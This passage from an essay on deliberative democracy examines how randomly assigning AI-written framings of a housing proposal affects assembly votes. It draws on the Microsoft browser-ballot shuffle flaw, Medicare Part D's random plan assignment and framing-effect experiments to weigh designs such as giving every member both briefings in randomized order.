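An independent panel has less to gain from a particular result, but its members may share assumptions that none of them notices, and whoever appoints them has some influence over the set. The organizers could ask a second panel to draw up its own set without seeing the first, then test both. Differences are likely even if both panels are honest. Walgrave and colleagues cite a comparison of two Dutch voting advice tools from 2006, in which only 43% of people who used both got the same advice. The tools may have differed in their calculations as well as their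 statements.

Finally, the participants could write the wordings themselves and the organizers could draw some by lot. Suppose each of the 75 voters with a firm view writes one wording for their own side. On average, 34/75 of the wordings drawn, or 45.3%, favor yes. The followers then split in the same proportion as the voters with firm views, so the expected yes vote is also 45.3%. This removes the pull toward one half that equal weighting causes, but it gives the minority's arguments less exposure.

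The number of wordings matters too. If the organizers draw only six and share them out equally, at least four will favor yes in about a quarter of draws. Four is enough to pass the proposal on average, even though most voters with firm views oppose it. Using all 75 wordings would avoid this.

Merging duplicates is also harder to justify here. If 20 voters submit the same slogan, merging the copies would treat 20 people as one, but leaving them in would reward a campaign that hands out ready-made text. The organizers might ask people to write their wordings in the room, without an AI assistant that could make them sound alike, so that copies are more likely to reflect real agreement.

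Control can be divided among several parties. The camps could write the framings, a panel could check the facts and set the weights, and someone else could run the random draw.

### Control of the draw

Someone who has no influence over the set can still change the result by controlling the draw. Suppose each side has one framing, and each framing goes to 50 of the 100 voters. If 20 of the 25 followers get the pro-yes framing, the yes vote is 54%. Anyone who counts the briefings will still find a correct 50–50 split. An AI system that has already talked to the voters might be able to guess who the followers are.

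Someone who wants a particular result may only need to repeat an honest draw until it produces that result. If a separate coin toss decides each voter's framing, at least 17 of the 25 followers get the pro-yes framing about 5% of the time, and the proposal passes. A person who knew who the followers were would need about 19 draws on average to get this outcome.

A random draw can also go wrong by accident. In 2010, under an agreement with the European Commission, Microsoft began showing European users of Internet Explorer a screen for choosing a browser. IT World Canada reported that an earlier plan had listed the browsers alphabetically by maker, which would have put Apple's Safari first. After rivals objected, Microsoft agreed to show the five leading browsers in random order each time.

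A Slovak technology site, DSL.sk, noticed that the order didn't look random. Rob Weir (2010), in *Doing the Microsoft Shuffle*, copied the code from the public website and ran it 10,000 times in Internet Explorer. Microsoft's browser came last 50% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from a fair shuffle. Google's Chrome was in the first three places 88% of the time. When Weir ran the same code in Firefox, Safari came last 53% of the time.

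The code used a standard sorting function, which repeatedly compares two items to decide which should come first. Microsoft's programmers made each comparison depend on a new random number, in effect a coin toss. Sorting functions need consistent comparisons, so the outcome depended on the sorting method of the browser running the code. No fixed number of coin tosses could have given a perfectly fair result anyway, because n tosses have 2ⁿ equally likely outcomes, which can't be divided equally among five browsers.

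Weir recommended the Fisher-Yates shuffle, known since 1938. It picks one of the five browsers at random for one position, then one of the remaining four for the next, and so on, which makes all 120 orders equally likely. In a test of 10,000 runs, each browser appeared in each position between 19% and 21% of the time.

Weir, who worked for IBM, thought the error was a beginner's mistake and saw no sign of intent. Microsoft at first replied that the code setting the order "randomly generates the results," but had changed it by March 6. iTnews' *Microsoft amends code for browser ballot screen* quotes a Microsoft director thanking the developers for their suggestions.

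Correcting the shuffle didn't settle who chose the browsers being shuffled. According to Mozilla's *Talk around the Browser Choice screen* (2010), several browser makers petitioned for more visibility because users saw seven of the twelve browsers only if they scrolled to the right. A fair shuffle of the first five gave each of them a 20% chance of first place and gave the other seven no chance.

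Each user saw only one order at a time, so the error was visible only when many screens were compared. Weir suggested that the Commission regularly audit the orders people received. For an assembly, testing the code would be more useful. If a faulty draw put one of five options first 25% of the time instead of 20%, about 25 members out of 100 would see it first instead of 20, which could easily be chance. In 10,000 test runs, the difference between 2,500 and 2,000 would be unmistakable.

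Testing the code doesn't show that the organizers ran it only once. To show this, they could publish the code and a numbered list of voters, then choose a starting number in public, for example by rolling dice. The same code, list and starting number always produce the same assignment, so anyone could repeat the calculation. California's public letter draw gives similar protection without a computer.

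The organizers need to fix the set of framings and its weights before they roll the dice to get the random seed. If they knew the seed first, they could reorder the framings until the assignment suited them. Publishing the set in advance also gives the camps time to object to a duplicate or a false claim. But voters might then read all the framings beforehand, which would make it harder to measure the effect of each.

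The organizers could instead show the full set of framings to the camps in confidence and publish only a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single letter. After the vote they would release the text, and anyone could check it against the fingerprint. Residents outside the camps would lose the chance to object before the vote, so this makes sense only if measuring the AI's influence justifies the secrecy.

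## Fair to the options, fair to the person

Randomizing framings can be fair to yes and no as options and still leave each voter with a slanted briefing. Even in an honest draw, a member who receives one framing hears only one side before voting, and knowing that someone else heard the other side doesn't help that member.

### From the total to the person

The argument that randomization protects participants has three steps:

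1. Each presentation reaches only some of the participants, so no presentation dominates the total.
2. If no presentation dominates and their effects offset one another, the AI's choice of wording doesn't steer the total.
3. If the AI's wording doesn't steer the total, it doesn't steer the participants.

Randomizing framings averages AI influence out of the total if the framings are about equally strong, the weights are fair and the versions share no influence. Even then, individual participants may have been influenced, because the total also stays the same when equal numbers of people move in opposite directions.

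Separate coin tosses stop the assembly's 25 followers from all voting the same way, but each still votes as the briefing suggests. Suppose that, with time and full information, 15 of them would prefer yes and 10 would prefer no. If everyone gets the pro-yes framing, 10 people vote against their own preference, and if everyone gets the pro-no framing, 15 do. With separate tosses, each follower has an even chance of getting the framing that opposes their preference, so an average of 12.5 vote against it. The average is the same under a single draw, however the followers' preferences are divided.

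One could reply that a vote is a collective decision, so a mistaken yes and a mistaken no cancel out. In this example they don't fully cancel, because on average 7.5 people who prefer yes vote no and only 5 who prefer no vote yes, which again pulls the result toward one half. Even when the outcome is right, members go home with a one-sided understanding that they may repeat to neighbors or rely on at the next vote. Organizers could accept that if they had promised only a fair count, but an assembly that invites residents to spend weekends learning about a question has promised them more than that.

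### Medicare's random drug plans

The United States has tried random assignment on millions of people where a bad assignment was costly. In 2006 Medicare, the federal health program for older and disabled people, began covering prescription drugs through private plans under Part D. According to Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008), 6.2 million people on low incomes had to move to Part D from Medicaid, the program for the poor. They could choose among the cheapest basic plans in their region, and anyone who didn't choose was randomly assigned one of them.

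Congress had written the lottery into the law. The Social Security Administration's *Part D—Voluntary Prescription Drug Benefit Program* tells officials to enroll these people "on a random basis among all such plans," but lets the enrollees decline or switch. *Auto-enrollment Process* (2005), a notice from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains that the draw would start with insurers rather than individual plans. If every insurer has the same chance, none can win extra customers by offering several similar plans. Similarly, giving each camp a fixed half of the weight prevents either from gaining influence by offering several similar framings.

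The lottery was fair to insurers but matched patients poorly, because the plans covered different drugs. Plans covered between 76% and 100% of the drugs these patients took most often. In Maine, the lottery put only a third of patients in plans that covered every drug they had recently taken, and a quarter in plans that covered less than 60% of those drugs.

Thaler and Sunstein compare assigning drug plans by lottery to a school cafeteria arranging its food at random. They accept that someone could call this fair-minded and principled, but note that students at some schools would end up eating pizza, egg rolls and ice cream. They call it "somewhere between callous and irresponsible" to assign drug plans without considering people's needs. They also cite a survey in which more than 22% of these patients said they had stopped taking some medication because of problems with the new plan. That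 figure doesn't isolate the lottery's effect, since everyone in the survey had also just changed programs.

Later data allow a cleaner comparison because, when a plan became too expensive for the subsidy, officials moved many of its low-income members to another plan picked at random. Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2021), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, found that the move reduced these members' drug spending by 6.4% on average. The drop was 12.6% in plans that covered few of the person's drugs and 4.3% in plans that fit better.

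The right to switch did little to protect them. Of the new low-income enrollees, 84% stayed in the plan the lottery had picked, and nearly two-thirds of those still hadn't made a choice of their own five years later. Among the people officials had moved, fewer than one in ten chose for themselves, and the rate differed by only 2.3 percentage points between the best-fitting and worst-fitting plans. That small difference gives little support to some economists' suggestion that a bad default might jolt people into choosing.

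Maine replaced the lottery's results with what its supporters called intelligent assignment. Officials checked ten plans against three months of each patient's prescriptions and moved anyone whose plan covered less than 80% of their drugs, unless the person objected. They moved more than 10,000 people and afterwards reported that every patient's plan covered at least 90% of their drugs.

### What can be said for the lottery

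The simplest defense is that a lottery treats competing companies equally and leaves officials no room to favor one. Thaler and Sunstein doubt the value of this. They argue that nobody thinks every carmaker deserves the same market share, and that better plans should attract more customers.

The government's official reason was that prescriptions change, so last year's drugs may not predict next year's. This reason is weak because many older patients take the same drugs for years, and an imperfect prediction is still better than choosing a plan at random.

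An insurance actuary writing for Econlib (2014) argues that if everyone moved to the plan that paid out most for them, claims would rise, and so would premiums, because insurers base premiums on expected claims. The actuary cites a study by the economist Benjamin Handel of a large firm where 559 employees could have saved money by switching plans, however much care they needed, and only 11% did. In Handel's model, employees would have been worse off as a group if they had been more alert. Sicker people would have gathered in the low-deductible plan, raising its premium and forcing out healthy but cautious colleagues.

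That is a real drawback of matching, but it supports the lottery only indirectly. The employees Handel studied paid part of their premiums and chose between more and less generous coverage. A subsidy covered the premium for Medicare's poorest patients, and much of their problem was that the plan didn't list their drugs.

The lottery is easier to defend for briefings than for drug plans, because a prescription record shows roughly what a patient needs before anyone picks a plan, while no record shows what a member would conclude about a housing proposal after careful thought. An AI system could guess from earlier conversations and send each member the framing closest to that guess, in a political version of Maine's scheme. But the followers' votes would then depend on the guess, which whoever controlled the AI would also control. Choosing the one framing that suits most people has the same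 problem, and it also fails the minority. With pensions, for example, Goldin and Reck found that employees likely to leave the firm within two years disproportionately preferred not to enroll.

Assembly organizers can also have each member read two briefings. Medicare's officials had no similar option, because a patient can't usefully belong to several drug plans.

### One framing each, or both for everyone

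*The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (Sniderman and Theriault, 2004) asked Americans about government spending on the poor and about a rally by an extremist group. People who heard a single argument tended to move with it, while people who heard opposing arguments together gave answers that followed their general political values more closely. If those values are a fair guide to what someone would want on reflection, showing each person both framings protects them in a way that randomly assigning each person one framing does not.

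Chong and Druckman (2007) found in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* that competition between frames changes their influence but doesn't remove it. They gave adults and students different mixes of arguments about urban growth and about an extremist rally. Opposed frames of similar strength roughly canceled out, but a strong frame outweighed a weak one, and a frame's strength mattered more than how often people saw it.

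Showing everyone both framings creates a risk that showing each person only one partly avoids. Suppose the AI writes a strong case for yes and a weak case for no, and the 25 followers would go along with either if they saw it alone. Under independent randomization, about half of them see only the weak case and vote no, so the expected yes vote stays at 52.5%. If all 25 read both cases and 20 find the yes case better, the yes vote rises to 60%. That is a good result if yes really has the better case, but a bad one if the AI held back the best arguments for no. Letting opponents write their own briefing therefore matters even more when everyone reads both cases.

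Experiments on logically equivalent wordings give another reason for caution. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave 292 Princeton students two versions of each of two problems, separated by other tasks. One problem was a well-known question about a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, students chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The other version described the same programs by the number who would die.

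Among students answering their first version, 25% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 57% did when they were described as lives lost. Many then repeated their answer on the second version, so the 72% figure for students who answered both the same way overstates how well they were protected from the wording. Of the 28% who changed their answer, three-quarters moved in the direction the wording suggested and a quarter moved the other way. The net difference between the versions was therefore only 14 points when the same people answered both, compared with 32 points in their first answers.

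The second problem, about two political candidates, gave similar results: 62% were consistent, and the net difference fell from 16 points to about 5. LeBoeuf and Shafir call this kind of consistency an artifact, because people were consistent with whichever version they saw first. An organizer who showed members both framings, asked for a vote after each, and counted everyone who voted the same way twice would overestimate the number of consistent voters.

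Thinking harder didn't make people less susceptible to the wording of the first version they saw, either. In another experiment, LeBoeuf and Shafir asked half of 365 students to justify their choices on up to seven problems, and the wording affected them about as much as it affected the others. The first wording also swayed students who enjoy demanding thought as much as it swayed the rest. They were only better at recognizing the problem in its second version and sticking to their answer. On the disease problem, 79% of them were consistent, compared with 65% of the rest.

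When people see the two versions side by side, the order can still influence their choices. Lawson, Larrick and colleagues (2021), in *Framing, Fast and Slow*, a conference poster about an experiment with 1,846 people, report that seeing both versions together made answers more consistent. In a separate study, they varied which version came first. When the version about gains came first, more people chose the safe option in both versions. They conclude that readers anchor on the first version and fit their second answer to it.

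These were hypothetical problems with logically equivalent wordings, and everyone had to give two answers. Members who read two sets of real arguments and vote once may be less attached to the first set. It would still be safer not to ask them to commit halfway through. The anonymous straw poll suggested earlier, held after each table has discussed its first framing, may make some members less willing to change their minds, so organizers who want the measurement could poll only a few tables.

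### Why the order still has to vary

When everyone reads both framings, one has to come first, so the original problem returns on a smaller scale. Suppose that after reading both, 15 of the 25 followers stop following their briefing and vote 8 to 7 for yes. The other 10 vote with whichever framing they read first. The table shows the yes votes in the assembly.

| What members read | Pro-yes framing alone or first for everyone | Pro-no framing alone or first for everyone | Half the members each way |
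|---|---|---|---|
| One framing | 65 | 40 | 52.5 |
| Both framings | 58 | 48 | 53 |

A fixed order would still decide the vote, since the proposal passes with 58 votes in one order and fails with 48 in the other. If a coin toss decides the order for each member, the average is 53 votes and the standard deviation falls from 2.5 votes to about 1.6. The proposal then fails or ties in about 5% of draws, compared with 21% when each member gets only one framing.

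A combined design could have each camp write its own briefing, at a similar length, and someone neutral check the facts. Every member receives both briefings. The organizers randomly assign half the members to each order, and nobody votes until everyone has had time for both. The organizers then publish the yes share for each group. A large gap would show that the briefing members received first still strongly influenced their votes.

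With two framings per side, it would make sense to alternate the sides, so that nobody finishes one side's case before starting the other's. There are eight such orders. Much longer sets are impractical because people stop reading. In a referendum, many residents may stop after the first page anyway and see only one framing each. Varying the order keeps those partial readers from all leaning the same way.

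Offering the other side's briefing only on request would be much weaker. Medicare patients could change plans at any time, but most kept the plan the lottery assigned them, even when it hurt them.

### A common basis for discussion

People who deliberate together need some facts in common. If only half the group has read that a housing plan could flood a nearby street, those members have to raise the risk and be believed, and the group may spend the session arguing about whether the risk is real. This is a serious objection to giving each member one framing, particularly when the framings stress different considerations.

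The organizers can partly address this by giving everyone the same core facts, such as the cost, the timetable and the legal effect, and varying only what surrounds them. Showing everyone both framings goes further, because members then differ only in the order they read them, and any difference in knowledge disappears by the time they vote. The New Haven groups' views on tax sharing converged in a similar way.

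If an AI writes the common core, any slant in it influences everyone in the group, and no one hears a different account from a neighbor that would give them reason to question it. The core should therefore be short, and both camps should have the chance to correct it before anyone else reads it.

### Whether it looks like deception

When a public body randomly assigns different accounts of the same question, its organizers can't tailor the account to please each listener. Campaigns do tailor their accounts when they promise one thing to homeowners and another to renters. Giving two citizens different accounts can look two-faced even when the draw is random, but few voters would feel cheated to learn that a neighbor's ballot listed the candidates in another order.

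Arguments are a harder case than names. A reader expects a campaign leaflet to take sides, but expects an official briefing to try to cover every side. If the organizers present a one-sided text as "the briefing," they mislead the reader even if every sentence is true. They can avoid this by labeling whose case it is and noting that another exists, though some members may react against a text they recognize as advocacy. Once members know the other side's case exists, the organizers also have little reason to withhold it.

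### Telling participants about the scheme

Organizers can tell people that the framings are randomized, because the canceling doesn't depend on secrecy. It requires only that the effects of the framings offset one another. Disclosure even helps, since people who don't know about the random draw may read a recommendation into the wording.

People who know their framing was drawn at random will probably still be influenced by it. LeBoeuf and Shafir note that even people who are aware of several frames usually can't merge them into one view, and feel pulled back and forth instead. This suggests that many people who follow their framing would still do so if they knew about the draw, which is bad for them but leaves the averaging intact.

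Disclosure may affect the two sides unequally. Suppose residents suspect that the council wants its plan approved. When told they have received the pro-yes briefing, one in five of the followers who would have voted yes votes no instead, while followers given the pro-no briefing vote as before. The expected yes vote drops from 52.5% to 50%. Pilots should therefore use the same announcement as the real vote, because disclosure may unbalance a pair of framings that would otherwise cancel out.

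Publishing every text in advance makes the framings' effects harder to measure, because participants can look up the version they weren't assigned. But those who do come closer to reading both sides, so publication hurts the organizers' research more than the fairness of the vote.

Keeping the randomization secret would be worse for acceptance than announcing it. Suppose a proposal loses by two votes and members learn a week later that half of them had read a case against it that the others never saw. Supporters could blame the draw, and even if an audit proved it fair, they could still complain that people had voted without hearing the other side. Nobody has tried the full scheme in a real vote, so we can only guess how participants would react to an announcement beforehand. The combined design seems much easier to announce, because the organizers can tell members that everyone will read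 the same two briefings and that half will start with the second.
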